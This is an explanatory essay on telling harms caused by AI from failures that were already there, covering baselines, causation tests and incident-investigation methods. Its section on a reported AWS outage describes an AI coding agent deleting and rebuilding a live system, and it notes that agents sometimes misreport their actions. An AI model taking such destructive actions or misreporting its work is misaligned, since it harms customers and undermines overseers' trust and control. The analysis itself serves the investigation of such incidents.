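# Telling harms that AI causes from failures that were already there

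## What it means to say that AI caused a harm

Attributing a harm to AI means deciding what part an AI system played in it. The system may have produced a new kind of harm, made an old problem worse, or repeated a mistake that people had been making for years. This is hard to decide because organisations add AI to records, rules and habits that already have faults.

In an invented case, a clinic uses a triage model, a program that reads a patient's record and estimates how urgently the patient needs care. A woman of 62 comes in tired and short of breath. Her record should list a heart condition, but a clerk left it out when the clinic changed its software nine years ago. The model gives her a low urgency score, the clinic sends her home, and she reaches hospital a day later than she should have. Before the clinic bought the model, a nurse made these decisions from the same records, and might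 well have sent her home too.

Whether the model caused the delay depends on what we compare it with. The stated alternative is called the baseline, and here it is the nurse. A counterfactual is a claim about how events would have gone if one thing had been different, such as what would have happened to this woman with the nurse instead of the model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses both ideas to define harm. A decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and the size of the harm is the expected gain from making a default decision instead.

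Suppose the nurse, given ten patients like this one and the same faulty records, would have sent seven home and kept three for treatment because she asked an extra question or thought they looked unwell. The model sends all ten home. Compared with the nurse, the model's expected harm to each patient is 0.3. Compared with a doctor who examines everyone and misses one in ten, it is 0.9. The two figures differ only because the baseline changed. How to choose a baseline fairly is a separate subject.

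Lawyers use a blunter version, the but-for test, to decide whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the suspected factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is attractive because people care whether an act made a difference. In the clinic's case, the harm would probably have happened anyway, at odds of seven to three.

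The test runs into trouble when more than one thing would have been enough to do the damage. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do so that investigators can replay it, puts the effect of a component X on a harm φ as

$$v(X) = P(\varphi) - P(\varphi \mid do(X \leftarrow \bot))$$

The second term is the probability of the harm with X switched off and everything else free to react. Since the harm did happen, the first term is close to 1, so v(X) is roughly the chance that switching off X would have prevented it. For the triage model, with the nurse stepping back in, that is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the same figure as before. If the clinic instead runs two models, and a low score from either one sends the patient home, switching off only one changes nothing because the other still sends her home. Each model therefore gets a value of zero, although switching off both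 would have given her a three-in-ten chance of avoiding the harm. Each vendor could cite its zero to deny responsibility. *HANSARD* calls this the laundering problem.

Courts faced this problem long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two culpable people each did enough to cause the damage alone, both are liable. When one sufficient cause takes effect before another, only the person responsible for the first is liable. On that reasoning, whoever ran the model can't escape liability by pointing out that the nurse never saw the record. Awkwardly, much then depends on how the clinic's conduct is described. Sending the woman home is an act, but failing to treat her is an omission, and courts mostly refuse liability for an omission when another omission would have been enough by itself to cause the damage.

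*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adopts a more inclusive condition from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Three things together were enough to send the woman home: the gap in her record, a model that scored her from the record alone, and a rule that low-scoring patients leave without seeing anyone. If any one had been missing, the other two would not have been enough. Each is therefore a contributing cause, a factor that helped produce the harm without being enough on its own. What the nurse would have done doesn't affect this, because she never did it.

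The gap in the record had been there for nine years without hurting anyone. A weakness that does no visible damage until something triggers it is called a latent failure. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, writing about accidents in medicine, prefers "latent conditions" and compares them to pathogens already in the body. Designers, managers and procedure writers create them, sometimes through sensible decisions. They do damage when they combine with local triggers and with active failures, which are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient. Reason pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, so that an accident gets through only when the holes line up. The nurse was one of the clinic's slices, and although she missed most patients, she caught three in ten. The clinic made a new hole when it removed her,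 and the clerk's old mistake doesn't account for it.

### Five possible findings

Once investigators choose a baseline, they can reach one or more of five findings about the AI system's part in the harm.

| Finding | Definition | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Created harm | Harm of a kind that would not have occurred on the baseline | The model reads a blank age field as zero and scores an 80-year-old as a newborn, which no nurse ever did |
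| Increased harm | Harm that existed on the baseline and that the AI made more frequent, more severe or more widespread | The model sends home ten patients with faulty records where the nurse would have sent home seven |
| Inherited harm | Harm the AI passes on from faulty data, rules or policy, and that the baseline would also have produced | The seven patients whom the nurse would have sent home too |
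| Exposed failure | A failure that existed before and became visible because people used, recorded or examined the AI | A review of the model's logs turns up 300 records with the same gap |
| Present but irrelevant | The AI was on the scene and played no part in the harm | The model scores a patient as urgent, and then the ambulance breaks down |

The ten patients fall into two rows, because seven of the harms are inherited and three are extra. There may be no way to tell which group a particular patient belongs to, because the nurse never saw her.

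Inheritance and exposure overlap for a different reason. Inheritance describes where a fault came from and exposure describes how people found out about it, so a case can involve both. The woman's case does if her family complains, the clinic pulls the model's logs, and somebody notices that her record has been wrong for nine years. A nurse's snap judgement leaves little to examine, whereas a model's inputs and scores may all be on file.

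Automation can also hide an old failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failing system by correcting for the drift, so operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A triage model that filled every blank field with a typical value would instead hide the missing data. A nurse who keeps finding blanks eventually complains, but if the model fills them in, the scores look complete and the blanks can multiply for years.

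Irrelevance is easy to confuse with inheritance because, under the but-for test, the harm would still have happened without the AI in both cases. They differ in whether the AI was part of the actual chain of events. The faulty record reached the patient through the model, whereas the broken ambulance had nothing to do with the model. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook for a public archive of AI failures, gives a clear example of irrelevance. A company's AI programme exposes employee data through conventional access controls, and no AI component causes the exposure. Editors leave such a case out. To count as implicated, a system must have played an important role in the chain of events, though it need not be the sole or dominant cause. Editors check this by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially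 the same way without the system. Applied strictly, that check would exclude purely inherited harms along with irrelevant ones, but Atherton and McGregor call it only "usually sufficient", which leaves editors some room to include inherited harms.

### Cause, responsibility and prevention

None of the five findings establishes who is to blame. Porter and colleagues, adapting the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separate four meanings of "responsible": being a cause of the event, having a task or duty that comes with a job, being liable in law, and being morally answerable. Being a cause is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility (employers who answer for their staff complicate this a little), but never sufficient. In negligence, a claimant must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. Moral blame requires that the person acted voluntarily, could reasonably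 have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty. The triage model can be a cause, but on Porter and colleagues' account it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so the remaining questions concern the clerk, the vendor and the manager who wrote the rule about low scores.

People confuse these senses often enough that some institutions have tried to avoid causal language. An NHS England document on patient safety investigations advised investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because it is associated with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this goes too far, and they are surely right, because investigators need to talk about causes to explain how a patient got hurt.

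Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, pointed out that we can often reduce injuries without knowing exactly what causes them. Pasteurisation makes milk safer even if nobody knows which germs were in it, and a machine guard protects a hand no matter why it came near. The clinic could have a doctor look at every breathless patient over 60, which would protect them whether the record or the model was at fault.

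Even if the model did contribute to the harm, changing the model may not be the best repair. Switching it off and bringing back the nurse would spare three patients in ten, which is the preventable share of this fix, or the part of the harm it would remove. Correcting the records might spare all ten.

Several groups have to answer these questions, and they don't all need the same answer. Accident investigators mostly want to know how the event happened and how to prevent the next one. Courts decide liability, and causation is one of its requirements. Regulators have to judge whether someone broke a rule and whether the product can stay in use. The editors of the AI Incident Database record publicly documented allegations and, as Atherton and McGregor stress, do not adjudicate every factual claim. All of them rely on the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use (the clinic), and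 on the developer, the organisation that built it (the vendor). The deployer will often face the question first and may hold the only logs.

### Bad information and bad systems

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. Some failures come from imperfect information, where the data were wrong and any decision-maker, human or algorithmic, would probably have gone wrong too. This is the but-for test with a human reader as the baseline. Santoro's main example is the 2026 US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, traced to an outdated database entry. Other failures come from imperfect systems, where the data are right but the inference is bad. A targeting system might correctly register that fighters used one civilian vehicle, then classify every similar vehicle as a target.

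Failures caused by bad information and failures caused by a bad system need different repairs, and different people are responsible for them. Whoever maintains and verifies the database is responsible for bad information, while those who designed the system, tested it and authorised its use are responsible for a bad system. Santoro argues that policymakers who treat every failure as a data problem will underinvest in testing, while those who treat every failure as a system problem will resist tools that might work well with better data.

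"Data", however, can mean either the inputs a system receives while running, such as the woman's record, or the examples developers used to train it. Santoro files faulty inputs under information and bias from training under systems, while granting that both are literally data problems. If the clinic's vendor had trained the model on thousands of records with heart conditions missing, the model would underrate heart disease even after somebody corrected this woman's file. Definitions of the "system" also differ. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include databases, operators and workflows, so an incident editor may place a fault inside the system that Santoro would place upstream of it.

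Santoro's civilian example shows how hard it is in practice to tell harms that AI causes from failures that were already there. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a model from the records company Epic Systems that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 study found that the model missed about two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine. Santoro attributes this to incomplete and inconsistently coded records, and argues that a clinician working from them would have had the same compromised information. But a clinician on the ward can also look at the patient, which is the advantage the hypothetical nurse had.

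Results from other hospitals make a pure information failure hard to believe. The usual score for such models is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and got 0.65. Bad record-keeping at one hospital can't explain a shortfall on that scale. But the results varied enormously between sites, which suggests that local conditions, possibly including the records, also mattered.

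Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. This suggests that version 2 is better and that the old model was part of the trouble, but the comparison is loose because the hospitals and patients were different. Version 2's performance also varied widely between institutions, and most of its alerts were false alarms. I suspect it would be wrong to stop at either the data or the model when explaining the trouble.

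Santoro allows for such mixed cases, calling the distinction only a "first cut" and proposing that investigators evaluate both the data and the system before closing with a finding on either. A wrong entry may produce one wrong decision in a manual process, but the same entry fed to an algorithm can produce many, and faster. The system can therefore inherit the error behind each harm and still increase the total harm. Santoro adds that a recent US executive order ruled out federal preclearance of AI systems, which leaves deployers to tell data failures from system failures themselves. In the clinic, the managers who kept the records and bought the model would have to do this.

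## Choosing what to compare the AI system with

An investigator who asks what would have happened without the AI has to say what would have taken its place. In the clinic it was a nurse, but it could have been a doctor, a different model or nobody. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare this to asking whether a treatment is effective, where the answer depends on whether the alternative is no treatment or a different one. They say that a question about harm is ambiguous until somebody names the comparison, and that it seems clear only when the context has already supplied one.

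An AI system can often be compared with several baselines, because an organisation that installs such a system tends to change other things at the same time. Suppose a benefits agency's staff used to review 400 claims a year for fraud and wrongly accused 140 people, or 35%. The agency then buys an AI system that flags 1,000 claims a year and wrongly accuses 300 people, or 30%. The AI system has a lower error rate than the staff did, but it wrongly accuses more than twice as many people.

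### Five baselines

| Baseline | Wrongful accusations on the baseline | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing 400 claims (the old volume) | 140 | 160 more |
| Staff reviewing 1,000 claims (the new volume) | 350 | 50 fewer |
| No fraud reviews | 0 | 300 more |
| The same AI without its defect, at a 10% error rate | 100 | 200 more |
| The best alternative available at the time, at a 6% error rate | 60 | 240 more |

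The old volume is what claimants experienced before the AI arrived, and the agency has records of it. Comparing the AI with it suits a question about the decision to buy the system, provided the system is the reason for the extra reviews. But this comparison combines the effects of two changes. Reviewing 600 more claims at the staff's error rate would have added 210 wrongful accusations, and the AI's lower error rate removed 50, for a net increase of 160.

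If parliament had ordered 1,000 reviews regardless of the tool the agency used, the fairer comparison would be with staff doing 1,000 reviews, because it isolates how well the AI decides. The vendor will probably prefer this comparison. Before accepting it, an investigator should find out whether the agency could ever have hired enough staff to do that many. The staff's 35% error rate may also be too low, because it comes from the 400 claims that staff chose to examine. If they picked the most suspicious claims, a larger share of the next 600 would involve innocent people, the staff's error rate would rise, and the AI might have prevented more than 50 wrongful accusations.

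Comparing the AI with no reviews at all attributes every wrongful accusation to it. People usually think about drugs this way. Richens and colleagues describe a patient who dies of an allergic reaction to a treatment. To find out what the treatment did, we compare it with no treatment, even though the guidelines called for it. For the agency, this baseline is most convincing if nobody needed the reviews or had the legal power to carry them out. Otherwise, it attributes to the AI mistakes that any fraud review would make, and it leaves out the fraud that reviews catch.

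Negligence law has its own baseline. Robertson (2009) describes an imaginary scenario that corrects the defendant's conduct just enough to make it non-negligent, "changing nothing else". The court then considers whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. For a product, the equivalent is the same AI without the alleged defect. Suppose the agency's system treats any two people with the same surname at one address as a couple hiding a shared income, and a version without that rule would wrongly accuse only 10%. The defect then accounts for 200 wrongful accusations. This figure helps in deciding on a repair and dividing responsibility between developer and deployer. But the alleged defect must be narrow enough that somebody could have removed it. "It accuses innocent people" is too broad, because nobody knows how to build a version that never does.

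The last baseline is the best alternative available at the time. In the table, a neighbouring agency uses similar software but has a caseworker phone each claimant before making any accusation, and only 6% of its reviews end in a wrongful accusation. This comparison fits a complaint that an agency should have chosen differently, and it excludes methods invented later.

"Best" has to mean the best policy across all claims, or the standard becomes impossible to meet. Richens and colleagues make this point about medicine, where there is nearly always some patient who would have done better on a different drug, and doctors don't call the first drug harmful for that reason. The dispute is harder when the best policy overall leads to a worse result for an individual. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than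 humans overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Even if the hospital accepts that a human would probably have caught the tumour, it can answer that using the system was the best policy, and that the family should compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy.

The baseline also determines which of the five findings applies. If the baseline is no reviews, all 300 wrongful accusations are created harm. If it is staff reviewing 400 claims, 140 are inherited harm and 160 are increased harm. If it is staff reviewing 1,000 claims, the agency's entire total is inherited harm, and the AI has reduced it.

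### The people behind a net figure

An AI system can prevent 50 wrongful accusations overall and still harm some people. Suppose the AI wrongly accused 300 people across 1,000 claims. Staff reviewing the same claims would have wrongly accused 200 of those people, plus 150 others whom the AI didn't accuse. The AI therefore left 100 people worse off and 150 better off, which gives the net figure of 50.

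Richens and colleagues designed their definition of harm to distinguish people whom an action harms from people it fails to help. They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills such a patient in 10% of cases (the 50% who would have recovered untreated, times the 20% whom it kills).

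Their formula for the harm done by an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

ā is the baseline, which Richens and colleagues call the default action, and U measures how well off the person is. To use the formula, we keep everything we know about the case, replace the action with the default, and list the outcomes y* that might have followed. For each outcome, we work out how much better off the person would have been, and weight the results by their probabilities. If she would have been worse off, the max sets that result to zero, so one person's gain can't cancel another's injury. The formula for benefit is the mirror image, and they prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. If an accusation counts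 as a loss of 1, the agency's AI does 150 units of good and 100 of harm.

The overlap of 200 is an assumption, though. No claimant goes through both processes, so the overlap can't be calculated from the totals of 350 and 300. If the AI wrongly accused someone, the chance that staff would have spared her (her probability of necessity) is 100 in 300 in this example. A real agency would have to estimate that chance statistically.

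### Where the but-for test fails

Agreeing on a baseline doesn't settle every individual case. Three versions of a story about Ana, an innocent claimant who is accused, illustrate this.

In one version, the AI flags Ana's claim and so does an older data-matching program that compares claims with tax records. Either flag is enough to trigger a letter, so neither program passes the but-for test, as with the clinic's two models. This is usually called overdetermination.

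In another, the AI sends its letter on Monday, which closes the file. Otherwise, a caseworker would have reviewed Ana's claim on Thursday and accused her based on the same bad data. This is pre-emption, where one cause prevents another from taking effect. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake when a rebel group is about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

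The third version has a monitor, a reviewer who must approve every flag. She approves Ana's without opening the file, which contains payslips that would have cleared her. The but-for test works here, because Ana would have escaped the accusation if either the AI had not erred or the reviewer had looked. But if a software fault had also stopped the payslips from loading, correcting only the fault or only the reviewer's failure to look would not have cleared Ana. Neither of those two failures would then pass the test, even though together they disabled the only check.

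Omissions also cause the opposite problem. If the payslips did load, anyone else in the building who could have opened the file and spoken up would be a but-for cause of Ana's accusation. The law deals with this by limiting liability to people who had a duty to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, with exceptions for those who have a special status, who undertook the task, or who created the danger. The second exception covers the reviewer, because she undertook the task when she took the job.

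### The NESS test

Porter and colleagues' more inclusive condition comes from the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in detail. Beckers (2020) formalizes the test in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, in a version that an investigator can follow step by step.

In the version where two programs flag Ana, the investigator first confirms that the AI flagged her and that the letter went out. She then looks for a set of conditions, all of which really held, that was enough to produce the letter. The AI's flag and the agency's rule that any flag triggers a letter form such a set. If she removes the flag, the rest of the set is no longer enough, so the flag is a cause. She can leave out the data match because a sufficient set need not include everything that happened.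 The same steps show that the data match is a cause too. When the chain of events is longer, she repeats the test for each link, and whatever begins an unbroken chain of such causes counts as a cause of the result.

Pre-emption is not a problem here. The caseworker never accused Ana, so the caseworker's accusation can't belong to any set of conditions that actually held, and Monday's flag is a cause. In the example with the monitor, the AI's flag was enough to produce the letter when combined with either the unopened file or the missing payslips, so both of those failures are causes.

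Fumerton and Kress (*Causation and the Law*, 2001) called Wright's work on actual causation the most successful and influential of recent years. Wright (*Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, 2021) reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it, although he is not a neutral source.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test looks formal but lacks a badly needed definition of sufficiency. Wright answers that a set is sufficient when it fulfils every condition in the "if" part of a causal law. Beckers accepts this and writes the laws as equations, which works well for software because the agency's rule about flags and letters is already close to an equation.

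Even then, the test can count too many things as causes. Suppose the AI clears Ana on Monday and the caseworker accuses her on Thursday. The clearance leaves the file open for the caseworker, and a chain of NESS causes runs from it to the accusation. Beckers rejects verdicts of this form and also requires a cause to make some difference to how the result came about. To check this, the investigator replaces the candidate cause with its alternative. If the same result still follows by the same route, or by part of it, the candidate is not a cause. Under this requirement the clearance is not a cause, but Monday's flag in the original story still is.

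### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but change the conditions under which we apply it. They describe a case using variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) sets three requirements. The cause and the result must both have happened. We must be able to hold some facts as they actually were and find that changing the cause changes the result. And the cause must contain nothing superfluous, since otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

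Three equations describe the Monday letter. The AI's letter goes out if the AI flags Ana. The caseworker's letter goes out if the file is due for review and the AI has sent nothing. Ana faces an accusation if either letter goes out. In fact, the caseworker sent nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and switch off the AI's flag, no letter goes out, so the flag is a cause. The caseworker's plan for Thursday is not a cause, because the accusation does not depend on it, whichever facts we hold fixed.

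The result is different for the two programs. If we hold the data match fixed and switch off the AI, the data match still sends the letter. Only changing both flags spares Ana the letter, so the two flags together are the cause and each is part of it. The unopened file and the missing payslips have the same structure. Halpern counts this as an advantage because the definition distinguishes a forest fire that needed both lightning and a dropped match from one that either would have started. The lightning and the match are each a full cause of the first fire, but only part of a cause of the second.

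But the AI's flag becomes a full cause if the investigator adds variables recording whether the letter came from the AI alone, the data match alone, or both. Halpern defends this verdict too, arguing that anyone who puts the mechanism into the model must care about it. That is reasonable, but it means two honest investigators can reach different verdicts on the same letter.

The theory of causes needs another addition to handle the onlookers who could have opened Ana's file. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) combines it with a theory of what normally happens. In later versions, we disregard imagined situations that are less normal than the real one. It is normal for a reviewer to open a file before approving it, but odd for an accountant from another floor to open it, so the reviewer's omission counts as a cause and the accountant's does not.

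### From causing to harming

An event can cause an outcome without harming anyone, because the outcome may be welcome. Beckers and colleagues base their definition of harm on Halpern's definition of causation and add a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An event harms her if it leaves her below that level, and if the event rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. It strictly harms her if, in addition, simply switching to the alternative would not have left her even worse off.

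Ana could expect not to face a false accusation. The AI's letter on Monday left her worse off than that, and if we hold fixed that the caseworker did not act, the letter was the cause. Without the AI, the caseworker would have accused her on Thursday, which is no worse than what happened, so the AI strictly harmed her. If the caseworker would also have stopped her payments, the AI would still have harmed her, but not strictly, and the agency could argue that the AI spared her something worse.

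Much of the disagreement in such cases is about which alternatives to include. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead and will crash into it in eight seconds. The driver, Bob, has ten seconds to respond to any alert. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob much more severely, so on that comparison the car did not strictly harm him. Bob adds a third option, alerting him anyway, and says he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle whether he is right, but it shows what evidence would be relevant to the dispute.

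Richens and colleagues would calculate two kinds of harm for Ana. The total harm, compared with the AI leaving her alone, is 0 because the caseworker would have stepped in. The direct harm, which leaves out the AI's effect on the caseworker, is 1. Ana's complaint is about the direct harm, but the agency needs the total to decide whether to keep the system.

Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to leave out gives an analyst too much room to tailor the result. They also point out that if following the guidelines is the default action, and the doctor in the allergy case follows them, the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and implies no approval, and that any action does zero harm compared with itself. They also offer a counterexample, in which an officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier. One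 enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Yet if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot, we can show that the officer caused the death, and the rival definition then has to call the officer's decision harmful.

The soldier example is a real difficulty for Beckers and colleagues, but the result of zero matters more for AI systems. An agency that has made the AI its standard procedure could use that procedure as the baseline and truthfully report that the AI did no harm. The formula can't prevent this, so somebody has to challenge the choice of baseline.

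### Is the choice a value judgement?

An obvious objection is that the choice of baseline already assumes the moral conclusion. Both groups come close to admitting this. Beckers and colleagues discuss a customer who leaves no tip. The customer plausibly harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The events are the same in both places, and only the baseline differs. Neither group offers a general method for choosing a baseline. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, concluded that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions.

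The benefits agency has the same problem. Anyone who compares the AI with no reviews assumes that claimants are not normally under suspicion. If they compare it with staff doing 1,000 reviews instead, they assume that the agency is entitled to investigate that many people.

The objection is right about part of the choice, but the rest is a matter of fact that documents can often settle. Budget papers may show whether the agency planned to expand its reviews before it heard of the AI, and whether it had the money to hire staff for them. Letters from the neighbouring agency may show whether anyone knew about the phone calls in the year of the purchase. We can't learn from these facts what claimants were entitled to expect, but we can use them to rule out a baseline that was never going to happen.

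For what remains, it is sensible to report the finding under several baselines. The results in the table don't contradict one another. The AI has a lower error rate than the staff had, 160 more people a year face a wrongful accusation than before, and a repair would spare 200. Beckers and colleagues and Richens and colleagues disagree about a good deal, but both groups count the freedom to vary the comparison as a merit of their definitions, because it exposes a hidden disagreement.

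If investigators list several results, each side can quote the one that suits it. The vendor can claim that the system prevented 50 accusations, and the claimants' lawyer can claim that it caused 300. Investigators can limit this by stating the question behind each figure and leaving out baselines that the facts have ruled out. If the agency could never have staffed 1,000 reviews, and no law required them, investigators should leave out the figure of 50. The vendor can still use the error rate to make its case.

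## Finding the causes of a single incident

Once investigators have a baseline to compare the AI system with, they still have to work out what happened. Root-cause analysis is a structured inquiry that works back from an event to the conditions that produced it. Engineers, doctors and aviation investigators have developed several methods for it, and two competent people using different methods can name different causes for the same event.

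In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI coding tools. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, engineers had let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December. Kiro's solution was to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions.

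Much less is public about the second outage. Amazon denied that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

### The order of an investigation

Preserving evidence comes first, because some of it will soon disappear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when an agent is involved: the prompts, the model's written reasoning and actions, the logs of the surrounding software, the exact model version and its settings, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and its agreements with some approved customers meant it kept none. Investigators who start in the sixth week may therefore find no logs.

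Investigators also need organisational records. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), these include approval pathways, oversight structures and changes that people made to the system after launch. Drafts can also be evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document about a separate run of outages, on the company's retail site, had at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. The removal may have been an honest correction or an evasion, and an investigator would need both drafts and the reason for the change to know which.

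The investigator next builds a timeline of what happened, when, and how each event is known. If an agent was involved, the timeline should be based on the state of the files and databases, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. Press accounts also need checking. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 reported agent incidents with the most detailed sources available and corrected 76 of the records. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

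The timeline should begin well before the visible trouble. For the December outage, it would start when somebody set up the engineer's access, and it would show whether Kiro asked for permission before deleting anything. Amazon says Kiro asks for permission by default, so either the engineer approved the deletion or the default didn't apply.

From the timeline, the investigator lists the conditions that may have contributed. The public accounts of the outage suggest four:

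- Kiro's plan to delete the environment;
- an engineer who let Kiro proceed;
- permissions broad enough to carry out the plan, which Amazon itself called "broader permissions than expected";
- the absence of a second person's approval, which the Financial Times reported AWS would normally require.

The investigator then needs to test each condition. The but-for and NESS tests are enough for some conditions. It also helps to look for days when the condition held and nothing went wrong. If engineers had worked with the same broad permissions for two years without an outage, the permissions could still be a contributing cause, but the investigator should look for what changed in December. With software, the investigator can sometimes do better by running the task again with the condition removed.

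Deciding where to stop is harder, because each cause has causes of its own. A person set the permissions, that person was following a policy, and a budget constrained the policy. A workable rule is for investigators to continue until they reach a condition that nobody could have changed or run out of evidence, and to record which of these ended the search. Stopping at the first human mistake is nearly always too early, since investigators can usually find out why the mistake was easy to make.

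### What each method counts as a cause

The simplest method is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. Investigators ask why the event happened, then why that happened, and so on for about five rounds, treating each answer as the cause of the one before it. In the clinic's case, the first answer is that the woman reached hospital late because the clinic sent her home. The next four are that the model scored her as low urgency, her record lacked a heart condition, a clerk left it out, and nobody checked the records after the software change. But someone else could ask why a low score was enough to send her home, which leads to the manager's rule instead. The method has no step for finding this second chain of causes.

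A fault tree can show several causal chains at once. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of a missile. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works down to the basic events that caused it, joining events with AND gates, where all of them must happen, and OR gates, where any one is enough. The smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to produce the harm are called minimal cut sets, and they closely resemble the sufficient sets of the NESS test. Sidhu and colleagues cite one attempt to use fault trees on AI incidents, in which language models inferred candidate causes from incident reports.

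Reason's Swiss cheese model counts both active failures and latent conditions as causes, but it gives investigators little guidance on how to find them. The psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned the model into a procedure for aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Investigators sort what they find into four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Because everyone uses the same categories, an airline can count how often each one appears across many accidents.

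In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed the AcciMap, a diagram with a row for each level of a society's control over a hazard, from government and regulators through company managers to staff and equipment. Arrows show how decisions in one row shaped conditions in another. Rasmussen thought that, under cost and workload pressures, people make ordinary decisions that each seem sensible to them but gradually move the organisation towards an accident. A budget cut can therefore be a cause even if nobody broke a rule. Because the AcciMap has no fixed list of categories, it can represent almost any cause, but two analysts may draw quite different maps of the same incident.

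Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, moved further from the idea of a chain. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, operators and software are all controllers, and each gives instructions, receives feedback and relies on a picture of what it controls. Accidents happen when these controllers together fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as "nobody deletes a live system without approval". The causes are the flaws in control, including missing feedback and inaccurate pictures of the system.

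CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method that goes with STAMP. The analyst states the loss and the constraint that should have prevented it, then draws the controllers and the links between them. For each controller, the analyst asks what it did, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommends changes.

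In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) defend this approach for AI. They argue that accidents can occur when no component has failed, and they criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The criticism applies better to the familiar picture of drifting holes than to Reason's account, in which designers and managers create many of the holes.

### Three readings of the December outage

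| Condition | Fault tree | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro's deletion | One of two ways to trigger the outage, the other being a person's command | A precondition if Kiro is equipment, an unsafe act if Kiro is an operator | An action by a controller whose picture of the system may have been wrong |
| The broad permissions | Necessary on both routes | Unsafe supervision, or an organisational influence if they followed from policy | A constraint that AWS did not enforce |
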